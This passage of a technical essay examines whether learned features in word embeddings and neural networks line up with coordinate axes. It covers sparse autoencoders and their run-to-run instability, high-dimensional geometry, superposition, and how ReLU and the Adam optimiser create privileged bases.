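The first term has the same rotation symmetry as SGNS, with $D$ in the role of the context table, but the other two ingredients break it. In the two-group example, rotating by any small angle makes one coordinate negative for one of the groups, which the non-negativity rule forbids. This happens only because the groups already touch the edges of the allowed region. Groups at 18 and 72 degrees from the first axis could rotate by up to 18 degrees either way without breaking the rule.

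The sparsity penalty covers this case because it favours vectors that lie on axes. The groups at 18 and 72 degrees have a total penalty of 2.52. Rotating them together until one lies on an axis lowers the total to 2.40, so the penalty pushes them there. The axes can still be reordered, but that doesn't affect their meaning.

Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, applied the same idea to finished word vectors and gave them more coordinates. In a word-intrusion test, people found the sparse vectors more interpretable than the originals. Park's team got the opposite result with their distance ratio, which was 1.089 for sparse skip-gram vectors with 3,000 coordinates and 1.258 for the original vectors. The ratio may understate the interpretability of sparse vectors, because two words that share few nonzero coordinates are almost at right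 angles even if they are related, so all the distances are near 1 and so is the ratio. The human test seems more trustworthy here because it doesn't depend on distances.

Subramanian and colleagues, in *SPINE* (2017), used an autoencoder, a small neural network that turns each word vector into a longer list of numbers and is trained to rebuild the original vector from that list. The loss combines the rebuilding error with a penalty on coordinates that are active for too many words and a term that pushes each value towards 0 or 1.

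### Sparse autoencoders on language models

Researchers now apply the same design to the activations of large language models, to find more readable units than individual neurons, many of which respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder computes

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $h$ is an activation vector, $\hat h$ is its reconstruction, and $z$ is a list of non-negative numbers called latents. There may be tens of thousands of latents, but only a few dozen are active at a time. Some versions achieve this with a penalty on the sum of $z$. Others, called TopK, keep only the $k$ largest values. Each latent has a direction in the activation space, given by its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$.

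The penalty applies to $z$, not $h$. If we rotate all the activations and rotate the autoencoder's weights to match, the latents and the loss stay the same. The directions the autoencoder finds may therefore lie anywhere relative to the neurons, so a readable latent is not evidence about whether the neuron axes are special.

The directions that a sparse autoencoder finds depend partly on its random starting weights, not only on the activations. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the starting weights. Since the order of the latents is arbitrary, they used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one autoencoder with one in the other so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible. They paired the encoder weights and the decoder weights separately,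 and counted a feature as shared if both pairings agreed and both cosines were at least 0.7. For the small model Pythia 160M, two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with 131,000 latents each shared 30%.

Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one autoencoder had no counterpart in the other eight. The overlap increased with longer training and decreased with more latents. Many latents without a counterpart were still interpretable, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. In the 2025 preprint, Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between runs to the many local optima of the loss.

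Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more structure in the disagreement. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. They called a feature stable if it came back in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it came back in at most 5%. Their criterion was looser than Paulo and Belrose's, because any decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 counted as a match. The type of autoencoder made a large difference:

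| type | average active latents | variance explained | stable | unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| penalty on the sum of $z$ | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold per latent) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

More training data didn't remove the instability of TopK. The unstable share levelled off at about 8% with 10 billion tokens.

Deleting stable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features differed from run to run but lay in roughly the same subspace each time, and that subspace had fewer effective dimensions than the stable features' subspace. To show how this can happen, Gerasimov's team built a small artificial dataset with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80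 almost perfectly in every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. Many sets of directions describe a crowded plane about equally well, so the starting weights determine which set a run finds. The sparsity rule removed the rotation symmetry from the space as a whole, but the symmetry approximately remains inside the plane. The team notes that this doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model has the same cause.

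Two autoencoders can also learn quite different features even when both reconstruct well. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For a TopK variant on Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction with 5 million tokens was already close to the reference, but only 2% of the features matched by a criterion like Paulo and Belrose's. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched. Two of the three example pairs in the paper have the same index in both autoencoders, which is very unlikely by chance with at least 16,384 latents. The runs therefore probably began with the same random weights, and independent runs would agree less.

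Ghosh and colleagues also proved that the features from a sample and from the full data converge under certain conditions. One condition is that all the best solutions have the same directions, apart from their order. This may not hold for the crowded plane in the artificial dataset.

Readable descriptions also cannot replace a check on reproducibility. Gerasimov's team trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well, but very few of the features reappeared between runs. Heap et al. (2026) recommend in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that researchers routinely compare their autoencoders with randomised baselines of this kind.

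## How empty a high-dimensional space is, and what chance gives each axis

Rotations, ICA and sparsity penalties are all deliberate ways of choosing axes. A 300-dimensional space has far more room than any vocabulary can fill, but that emptiness is no reason to expect ordinary training to place each group of words near its own axis.

### Where the room is

The 300 axes divide the space into $2^{300}$ regions, one for each pattern of plus and minus signs. Even if each of the 189,533 words in Levy and Goldberg's Wikipedia vocabulary had its own region, the words would occupy fewer than one in $10^{85}$ of the regions. Eighteen coordinates have enough sign patterns to give every word a different one.

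Almost none of this space is near an axis. The middle of a region is the direction in which all 300 coordinates have the same size, 0.058, and it makes an angle of 86.7 degrees with every axis. The axes run along the edges, where $2^{299}$ regions meet. High-dimensional cubes are similar, and *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) compares them to hedgehogs. If a 768-dimensional cube has sides of length 1, the axes leave it through the middles of its faces, 0.5 from the centre, while its corners are 13.9 from the centre.

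Intuition from three dimensions is misleading in high-dimensional space. The squares of a unit vector's coordinates add up to 1, so in three dimensions at least one square is 1/3 or more, and every direction lies within 55 degrees of an axis. The 40-degree angle between "information" and the "data" axis in the first count table is therefore unremarkable.

### Random directions are nearly perpendicular

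Choose two directions at random in $d$ dimensions. We can turn the space until one of them is the first axis, and the cosine between them is then the first coordinate of the other. The squares of its $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, which must be $1/d$. The typical size of the cosine is therefore $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.058 in 300 dimensions and 0.036 in 768, or 87.9 degrees. (Luisto calls this the expected cosine. Strictly, the expected cosine is 0, because positive and negative values are equally likely, and $1/\sqrt d$ is the root-mean-square.)

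Trained vectors are farther from perpendicular than this. Luisto measured the cosines between all pairs of input embeddings in 13 language models. The average was 0.27 for GPT-2 and 0.44 for one version of BERT, both with 768 dimensions. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, averaged 0.02, but its cosines varied about 1.5 times as much as those of random vectors. A positive average means that the vectors share a component, as SGNS vectors do in their narrow cone.

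To find out how often chance produces a large cosine, we need the fraction of the sphere within a given angle of a direction $u$. This region is a spherical cap. A short argument bounds its size:

1. Take all the unit vectors whose cosine with $u$ is at least $t$, and join them to the origin. This gives a cone that fills the same fraction of the unit ball as the cap covers of the sphere.
2. If $t$ is at most 0.71, the whole cone fits inside a smaller ball, with its centre at $tu$ and a radius of $\sqrt{1-t^2}$.
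3. The volume of a ball is proportional to the $d$-th power of its radius, so

$$\text{fraction of the sphere in the cap}\;\le\;(1-t^2)^{d/2}\;\le\;e^{-dt^2/2}$$

Andrews (2010) derives a similar bound in *High-Dimensional Measures and Geometry* by cutting the sphere into parallel slices. The dimension is in the exponent, so a cap that covers a large share of the sphere in three dimensions covers almost none of it in 768.

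### How many nearly perpendicular directions fit

At most 768 directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another in 768 dimensions. If we allow cosines between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ for a fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, the limit grows exponentially with the dimension $d$. We can keep adding directions that satisfy this rule until no more fit. Every direction then has a cosine of at least $\varepsilon$ in absolute value with some chosen direction, since otherwise we could have added it. For each chosen direction, the directions that meet this condition form two opposite caps, which together cover at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$ of the sphere. There must therefore be at least $\tfrac12e^{d\varepsilon^2/2}$ chosen directions.

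*Blessing of dimensionality* (2018) credits Kainen and Kůrková with discovering this effect in 1993. *On Graphical Models and Convex Geometry* (2021) gives their bound without the factor of one half. With that factor, the bound guarantees about $10^{15}$ directions in 768 dimensions for $\varepsilon=0.3$, but only 47 for $\varepsilon=0.1$, fewer than the 768 axes. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a classical theorem about mapping points into fewer dimensions, gives a weaker guarantee at this size. Luisto calculates that applying it directly guarantees only 13 directions for $\varepsilon$ of about a third. The guarantee is weaker because the lemma has to preserve the distances between any set of points, which is a much harder task.

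In practice, far more directions fit than the guarantee for $\varepsilon=0.1$ suggests. Luisto generated sets of directions in several ways, including starting at random and moving them apart step by step. The table gives the largest cosine, ignoring signs, between any two directions in the best set of each size:

| directions | 32 dimensions | 128 | 768 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.389 | 0.148 | 0.032 | 0 |
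| 3,000 | 0.444 | 0.197 | 0.057 | 0.032 |
| 8,000 | 0.498 | 0.246 | 0.082 | 0.053 |

In 768 dimensions, 8,000 directions can all be within five degrees of perpendicular to one another, which is more than ten times the number of axes. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) points out that the extra directions don't add dimensions. Among any 769 directions in this space, at least one is a linear combination of the others. A network can still use the extra directions to store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition.

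None of this favours the axes, because Luisto's step-by-step method depends only on the angles between directions, so any rotation of a finished set is just as good. A set of exactly perpendicular directions can even be as far from the axes as possible. In 768 dimensions there are 768 perpendicular vectors whose coordinates are all 0.036 or −0.036, and each is 87.9 degrees from every axis. A network could represent 768 features along these vectors without interference. Together with the axes, they make 1,536 directions with no cosine above 0.036 between any two, slightly better than the 0.041 for the best set of 1,500 in Luisto's simulations.

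Comparing areas is a poor way to predict how many directions fit in a space. Luisto divided the area of the sphere by the area of the cap that each perpendicular direction needs to itself. In 768 dimensions, this gives a limit of about $7\times10^{116}$ perpendicular directions, but the true limit is 768.

### The largest coordinate of a random vector

Each coordinate of a random unit vector is the cosine of the angle between the vector and an axis. In 768 dimensions, the coordinates are close to normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.036. Each has a probability of about 0.0009 of exceeding 3.3 standard deviations in absolute value, which gives an even chance that none of the 768 does. The largest coordinate is therefore typically about 3.3 × 0.036 = 0.12, which puts the nearest axis 83 degrees away. Only about one random vector in a hundred has a coordinate above 0.157 in absolute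 value, which corresponds to 81 degrees.

O'Rourke, Vu and Wang (2016), in *Eigenvectors of random matrices*, prove that the largest coordinate of a random unit vector is very unlikely to be much more than $\sqrt{2\ln d/d}$, which is 0.13 here, slightly above the typical largest coordinate. They also show that in high dimensions, the largest quarter of the coordinates holds about 72% of the squared length and the largest half about 93%. A bar chart of a random vector therefore has some tall bars and many short ones, and is easy to mistake for a sparse code.

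For a vector to lie within 60 degrees of an axis, one of its coordinates must be at least half the vector's length. In 768 dimensions there are 1,536 caps to consider, one at each end of each axis. By the looser form of the bound, each covers at most $e^{-96}$ of the sphere, so the total probability is

$$1536\times e^{-96}\approx 3\times10^{-39}$$

which is below $10^{-38}$. The sharper form, $(1-t^2)^{d/2}$, reduces this to about $2\times10^{-45}$. The last column below uses the sharper form:

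| dimensions | typical coordinate | typical largest coordinate | angle to nearest axis | chance of an axis within 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.058 | 0.18 | 80° | below $10^{-15}$ |
| 768 | 0.036 | 0.12 | 83° | below $10^{-44}$ |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.06 | 87° | below $10^{-251}$ |

If all 189,533 words in the vocabulary had random vectors in 300 dimensions, even the word best aligned with an axis would typically be about 71 degrees from it. The chance that any word came within 60 degrees of an axis would be at most about $2\times10^{-11}$.

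Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation for a trained vector that lies close to an axis. The emptiness of the space can't explain it either, because the sphere is the same in every direction. Any argument that empty space draws points towards the first axis would apply equally to a direction that mixes all 768 coordinates. The cause must treat the axes differently from other directions.

### How much of the space trained models use

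The vectors in a trained model don't spread evenly in all directions. The participation ratio measures how many directions they effectively use. Subtract the average vector, find the principal components, and let $\lambda_i$ be the variance along component $i$. Then

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

If $k$ components have equal variance and the others have none, the ratio is $k$. In two dimensions, variances of 5 and 5 give a ratio of 2, and variances of 9 and 1 give 100/82, or 1.22. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) traces the measure to work from 1970 and explains that subtracting the average matters because a strong shared direction would otherwise dominate the result.

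The ratio also determines how close to perpendicular the vectors typically are. If $x$ and $y$ are two independent vectors from the cloud, measured from its centre, the average of $(x\cdot y)^2$ is $\sum_i\lambda_i^2$ and the average squared length of each is $\sum_i\lambda_i$. If the lengths don't vary much, the typical size of the cosine is therefore about $1/\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$, which is $1/\sqrt d$ when the cloud uses all directions equally.

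In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained nine transformers the size of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers and a 768-wide residual stream. Four runs failed. In the other five, the participation ratio averaged about 25 over layers 0 to 6, fell to roughly 10 in places, and rose to 70 or more at the output. With a ratio of 25, two centred vectors have a typical cosine of 0.2, more than five times the chance level for the full 768 dimensions.

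The ratio depends heavily on which vectors one measures. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports ratios of 98 to 107 out of 768, averaged over the first five layers, for tables that hold one vector per token at each layer. Two of the failed training runs collapsed at one layer to ratios of 2.2 and 1.1. The failed runs scored better on the paper's measure of model legibility because they had less variety left to predict.

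Wider models don't necessarily use more directions. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) studied models with residual streams between 2,880 and 8,192 dimensions wide. Guda removed the output direction of the predicted token and the few directions along which the prompts differed most. The remaining space had thousands of dimensions, but the participation ratio was only 33 to 65 in the ten instruction-tuned models. It was 36 for Llama 70B, which is 8,192 wide, and 65 for GPT-OSS 120B, which is 2,880 wide.

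These figures come from 224 prompts, made up of 14 questions in 16 wordings each. A cloud of 224 points can't have a ratio above 223, and 14 questions can't cover much of what a model represents. The ratio for the leading group of directions, which Guda had removed, was about 4 on these prompts and about 14 on a set of story openings. I would therefore read the figures as properties of the model and the prompts together. They are still good evidence that width alone doesn't increase the ratio, since every model had the same prompts.

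### A thin cloud on the diagonal

A low participation ratio doesn't mean that only a few neurons are in use. For example, a long, thin cloud of points in the plane, stretched along the diagonal where both coordinates are equal, might have a variance of 9 along the diagonal and 1 across it. Its participation ratio is then 1.22, so the cloud is nearly one-dimensional, but both coordinates have a variance of 5, so both axes are in use. Rotating the cloud by 45 degrees so that it lies along the first axis changes the coordinate variances to 9 and 1. The participation ratio stays at 1.22 because a rotation doesn't change the variances along the principal components.

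The same thing happens in 768 dimensions. If a cloud has 25 effective dimensions and a random orientation, each coordinate has about 1/768 of the total variance, give or take 28%. Every neuron would look about equally active, although the cloud is thin in almost every direction. Because the orientation is random, each vector in the cloud points in a random direction, so its largest coordinate is still typically 0.12 of its length.

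Some papers use "participation ratio" for a quantity that does depend on the axes. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) replaces $\lambda_i$ with the total squared activation of neuron $i$, and reports about 1,000 effective dimensions for the MLP activations in the middle layers of one model. This version gives 2 for the diagonal cloud before the turn and 1.22 after it, and would give about 711 for the random 25-dimensional cloud. If both versions measure from the same centre, this one can't be smaller than the rotation-invariant one, and the two are equal only when the principal components can be chosen to lie along the axes. A large gap between them is a sign that the principal components aren't aligned with the axes.

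A third version describes a single vector, using the absolute values of its coordinates. A random direction in 1,152 dimensions would score about 733. *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers* (2026) applied this measure to the vectors that specify which class of object an image generator should draw. In five of the six class-based models with 1,152 dimensions, the score was between 18 and 26, which is too low to arise by chance. A few coordinates therefore hold most of the total. But in those five models the vectors had cosines of about 0.98 or more with one another, so the large coordinates mostly belong to a component that all the classes share. These coordinates reveal little about which class a vector represents.

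Models with the same effective dimension can use different directions. Oskin compared two of the successful runs, which differed only in their random seeds, after rotating one model so that their output directions matched. In the middle layers, the two models' directions for the same concepts were about 90 degrees apart, no closer than chance. Oskin then drew a random set of perpendicular directions before training and added a penalty that pushed models to organise their variance along them. These models also had a fixed rotation halfway through the network and a training term that kept the early layers away from the output directions. Seven of eight runs succeeded and adopted the chosen directions, and their scores on two language benchmarks stayed within the range of the ordinary models.

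## What makes training place a feature on one neuron

A random vector almost never lies near an axis, so if a trained network puts a feature there, something must treat the axes differently from other directions. In a transformer, the two main candidates are the nonlinear function inside each MLP block, which acts on every coordinate separately, and the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Either can create a privileged basis, in which the axes differ from other directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls this a minimal condition for asking whether a neuron has a meaning, though the neuron may still have none.

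### ReLU and rotation

If an MLP block had no nonlinearity, we could rotate its activations and adjust $W_{\text{out}}$ to match without changing the output, just as we can rotate the word and context vectors of SGNS together. With ReLU this no longer works, because rotating before ReLU gives a different result from rotating after it. Rotating (0, 1) by 45 degrees gives (−0.71, 0.71), which ReLU changes to (0, 0.71). If we apply ReLU first, (0, 1) stays the same and the rotation gives (−0.71, 0.71). We can still swap two neurons, or double a neuron's input weights and halve its output weights, without changing the output, but we can't mix neurons.

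Suppose we have two features, A and B, and two neurons with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero. If each feature has its own neuron, the activations are (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (1, 1) for both, and we can read off each feature correctly. If we rotate the arrangement by 45 degrees, A points along (0.71, 0.71) and B along (−0.71, 0.71), which the ReLU turns into (0, 0.71). The only linear readouts that are correct for each feature alone are then 1.41 × first activation for A and 1.41 × (second − first) for B. When both features are present, the activations are (0, 1.41), so the readouts give 0 for A and 2 for B instead of 1 for each.

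| features on | before ReLU | after ReLU | readout for A | readout for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 0 |
| B | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0.71) | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | (0, 1.41) | (0, 1.41) | 0 | 2 |

When both are on, the readout gives 0 and 2 instead of 1 and 1. ReLU changes nothing in that row. The error arises because the readout has to make up for the part of B that ReLU removes when B is alone. No readout can fully fix this, because B alone at strength 2 produces the same activations, (0, 1.41), as A and B together.

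Adding 0.71 to the first neuron's input removes the error. For feature strengths between 0 and 1, that input is then never negative, so ReLU passes every input through unchanged and the rotated arrangement works as well as the original. A nonlinearity therefore favours the axes only if the inputs reach the part where it bends.

Two papers from 2025 tested whether the activation function itself causes the alignment. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* used activation functions whose special directions seldom coincided with the coordinate axes, and the representations aligned with the functions' directions. Its companion paper, *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, compared activation functions with different symmetries to separate their influence from that of the optimiser and the wiring.

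### Why rare features can share neurons

In the rotated example, the readout fails only when A and B are on together. If each is on independently with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^2$. Each feature then has a squared error of 1, so the average total error is $2p^2$, which is 0.5 for features that are on half the time and 0.0002 for features that are on 1% of the time. The pressure to keep features on separate axes is therefore strong for common features and almost absent for rare ones.

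The same arithmetic allows two features to share a single number. Let the hidden value be $h=a-b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of the two features, and let the outputs be $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. These recover each feature correctly when the other is off, but when both are on at full strength, $h$ is 0 and both are lost.

The alternative is to store only A and always guess the average value of B. Suppose that a feature's strength, when it is on, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The average squared errors are then

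$$\text{sharing: }\frac{p^2}{3}\qquad\qquad\text{storing only A: }\frac p3-\frac{p^2}{4}$$

Sharing the neuron gives a lower loss than storing only A when $p$ is below 4/7. At $p=0.1$, the loss is 0.003 with sharing and 0.031 with only A stored. If errors on B matter a tenth as much as errors on A, the threshold drops to 0.16, because sharing also adds error to A, the more important feature.

This is the smallest case of superposition, and it depends on the nonlinear readout. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that any linear readout of two features from one dimension leaves at least half of the variance of each unexplained, whereas with a ReLU readout the unexplained fraction goes to zero as the features become rarer.

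A neuron can be polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated features, without superposition. In the rotated example, the second neuron responds to both A and B, but there are only two features in two dimensions, and their directions are at right angles. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by how much feature directions overlap and how well a readout recovers the features, without reference to neurons.

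### The toy models of 2022

Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied this trade-off in small networks with artificial data. Each input $x$ was a list of random feature values between 0 and 1, with most set to zero in the sparse versions. The network compressed $x$ into a shorter vector $h=Wx$ and was trained to reconstruct $x$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b)$. Errors on some features counted more than errors on others.

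With 20 features, five hidden dimensions and dense data, the network gave the five most important features perpendicular directions and ignored the rest. As the features became rarer, it stored more than five, and the less important ones were the first to share dimensions. At first they formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, like $a$ and $-b$ above. Networks with 30 dimensions and 400 equally important features also arranged the features in triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Features switched abruptly from being ignored to sharing a dimension, or from sharing a dimension to having their own.

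Features that tended to appear together ended up at right angles where there was room. Features that rarely appeared together tended to interfere, most often by pointing in opposite directions. The loss calculation predicts this, because interference increases the loss only when both features are on.

None of these arrangements favoured the axes. The hidden layer had no nonlinearity, and the output depended on $W$ only through $W^\top W$, which stays the same when the hidden layer is rotated. When Elhage and colleagues applied ReLU to the hidden layer as well, the features lined up with the neurons. They used ten features and five neurons, trained 1,000 networks at each level of sparsity and kept the one with the lowest loss. When the features were common, many neurons represented one feature each. As the features became rarer, more neurons became polysemantic. Even then, each feature typically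 occupied a particular set of neurons, and the polysemantic neurons represented only a few features each at first.

A weakness of this model is that the hidden ReLU doesn't help it rebuild the input. When the network could add a constant to each neuron, it learned positive constants, which kept the neurons in the range where ReLU is linear, as in the example with the added 0.71.

Computing absolute values requires the ReLU's bend at zero, because $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. A network with three features and six neurons learned exactly this formula, using two neurons per feature. In a network with 100 features and 40 neurons, each neuron again represented one feature when features were common, but features shared neurons when they were rare. When features were moderately rare, many neurons had a large weight for one primary feature and small weights for a few secondary features.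 The strongest activations of such a neuron come almost entirely from its primary feature, while its weaker activations can come from any of them.

Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks. But their results show that a coordinate-wise nonlinearity can align features with neurons and can also produce polysemantic neurons if the features are rare enough.

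### Other reasons for sharing

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treats the dimensions as a budget that the network divides among its features. If $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, including its length, its capacity is

$$C_i=\frac{|w_i|^4}{\sum_j(w_i\cdot w_j)^2}$$

A feature with its own dimension has a capacity of 1, and each feature in an equal and opposite pair has a capacity of 1/2. The best division of capacity depends on how much the loss would fall if each feature had slightly more. If two features have partial shares and extra capacity would reduce the loss more for one than for the other, moving some capacity to that one lowers the total loss. So at the best division, slightly more capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for either feature.

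Networks with the same loss can differ in how many features each neuron represents, and the neurons' starting biases can influence this. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) found that when neurons started with a negative bias, so that weak inputs didn't activate them, a large fraction of them came to represent a single feature each. This happened even with fewer neurons than features, and it did not increase the loss.

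Training can also favour shared neurons because they learn faster. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) worked out the training dynamics of ReLU networks on a task in which the input names an object and one of three contexts. The output lists the object's properties, some of which apply in every context and others in only one. In the network that gradient descent found, each context-specific group of neurons was active in two of the three contexts instead of just one. A group active in more contexts is trained on more of the data, so it learns faster. The groups also produced wrong outputs for some contexts, which other groups learned to cancel. Adding more contexts or more hidden layers strengthened the tendency to reuse neurons.

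### When different networks have the same neurons

If a nonlinearity ties features to neurons, separately trained networks might end up with matching neurons. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that this must happen under certain conditions. They consider two networks, X and Y, that solve the same task. Suppose that a linear map (plus a constant) converts the inputs of one layer's neurons in X into those in Y, and that another such map does the same one layer later. Neither map loses information. For ReLU, the argument runs as follows:

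1. The inputs to the next layer of X change in straight lines as the inputs to the current layer change, except where a neuron's input crosses zero. There the slope changes abruptly, which makes a kink.
2. A linear map that loses no information can't remove a kink or create one, so the next layer of Y must have kinks in the same places.
3. The kinks of Y lie where its own neurons cross zero. For each neuron of X there must therefore be a neuron of Y that crosses zero in the same place. Two linear functions with the same zero points are multiples of each other, so the two neurons respond in the same way, up to a scale factor.

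In the absolute-value task, neurons rotated by 45 degrees can't compute $|a|$ or $|b|$. $|a|$ has a kink where $a=0$, and $|b|$ has one where $b=0$. The rotated neurons have kinks where $a=b$ and where $a=-b$, and no weighted sum of their outputs has a kink where $a=0$. For example, $|a-b|+|a+b|$ equals twice the larger of $|a|$ and $|b|$.

The theorem covers only neurons that the task uses, those whose inputs cross zero and whose outputs the next layer uses. If a layer has 1,000 neurons and no network of that design can solve the task with fewer than 600 used neurons, at least 60% of the neurons must match. Another theorem shows that, for minimal networks on sufficiently hard tasks, if the last layers agree, the earlier ones must too. It is an open question whether large language models are close enough to minimal for this to tell us much about them. Matching neurons also needn't represent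 single features, because two networks could contain the same polysemantic neuron.

*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (Srivastava, Williams and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the choice of axes affects performance. The researchers trained 180 small image classifiers, adding a loss term that made one layer's neurons either match those of a reference network or avoid matching them. The matching networks classified images more accurately at every layer, with a larger gap for deeper layers. This fits the idea that some axes suit the task better than others. But a network trained to match a reference may also benefit from copying what the reference has learned, so I don't think the result isolates the effect of the axes.

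### Axes without a nonlinearity

The kink argument doesn't apply directly to the residual stream, since the network reads it and writes to it through matrices and no function bends each coordinate there. Yet specialised coordinates also appear in layers of this kind. Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, used the outputs of several vision models to predict brain scans of a person looking at images. They tested how well a small subset of coordinates predicted the scans before and after a random rotation. In some vision transformers, whose layer outputs have no nonlinearity, the original coordinates did much better than rotated ones. Among models with the same architecture, the effect was stronger after training on image-text pairs or without labels than after training on labelled images.

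Something in training must therefore be able to favour axes that the architecture treats no differently from other directions. The optimiser is the obvious suspect. Liu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Adam or Gauss-Newton?*, describe a large family of optimisers by one formula, which we can simplify to

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,U D\,U^\top g$$

Here $\theta$ is the vector of weights, $g$ is the gradient and $\eta$ is the learning rate. $U$ is a rotation that defines a set of axes, and $D$ sets a separate step size along each axis. For plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), $D$ is the identity matrix, so $UU^\top$ cancels. For Adam, $U$ is the identity, so the separate step sizes apply along the original axes.

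Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient. On the first step, this gives +1 or −1 for every weight with a nonzero gradient, whatever the gradient's size. The rotation in the first example turned the gradient (3, 4) into (0, 5). SGD moves the weights in the same direction whether we use the original or the rotated coordinates. Adam moves them along (1, 1) in the original coordinates but along (0, 1) in the rotated ones, which is (0.6, 0.8) when we turn it back, so the two Adam runs differ after one step.

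### Outlier coordinates and kurtosis

Tim Dettmers found that some coordinates in large transformers reached values up to 20 times those of any other. In 2023 Elhage and colleagues studied such outliers in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual stream coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates had at least one value with magnitude above 6, a threshold that picked out the extreme values.

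To avoid relying on a threshold, they used the kurtosis of each activation vector, computed over its own coordinates:

$$\text{kurtosis}=\frac{\frac1d\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^4}{\left(\frac1d\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2\right)^2}$$

where $\bar x$ is the average coordinate. The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space are close to normally distributed, which gives a kurtosis of 3. A sum of features that all point in random directions also gives about 3. If 1,279 coordinates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the remaining one is 20, the kurtosis is about 74. (ICA uses the same fourth-power statistic, but over the words on one axis instead of the coordinates of one vector.)

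A kurtosis well above 3 shows that the axes are special. They could still be special if the kurtosis is 3, because the feature values might be normally distributed. In the 200-million-parameter model, the kurtosis was far above 3, and randomly rotating the same activations brought it down to almost exactly 3.

Elhage's team then tested two explanations. One was layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each block. It depends slightly on the axes because it subtracts the average coordinate and gives each coordinate its own learned scale. The team replaced it with a version that does neither, and the model performed just as well, with outliers at least as strong.

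The other explanation was rounding error. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so it might help to keep large and small features in separate coordinates. But when Elhage's team rotated the residual stream of a trained model and all the matrices that read from or wrote to it, the loss barely changed. They also trained new models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers, and these reached essentially the same loss as the original, so training doesn't need the outliers.

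When every layer of a rotated model used the same rotation, the kurtosis of the stream was almost exactly 3. After the stream was rotated into the coordinates that the layers computed in, its kurtosis was as high as in the original model. Adam adjusted its step sizes along the axes of those coordinates, because the weights were stored in them. When each layer used a different rotation, only small traces of the effect remained, mostly in the early layers. The outliers therefore seem to need many layers that share the same axes. Elhage's team suspected Adam but said they had not conclusively shown it to be the cause.

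The direct test is to train the same network with both optimisers. A later replication used a transformer with 12 million parameters that learned to write children's stories. With Adam, its excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 during training. With SGD and momentum, which averages recent gradients but treats all directions alike, it stayed near 0. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps but reached the same loss, so poor performance can't explain the difference. Changing the optimiser therefore removed the effect in this model. This is only one small model, though, and SGD is too slow to repeat the test easily on a large one.

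### What newer work adds

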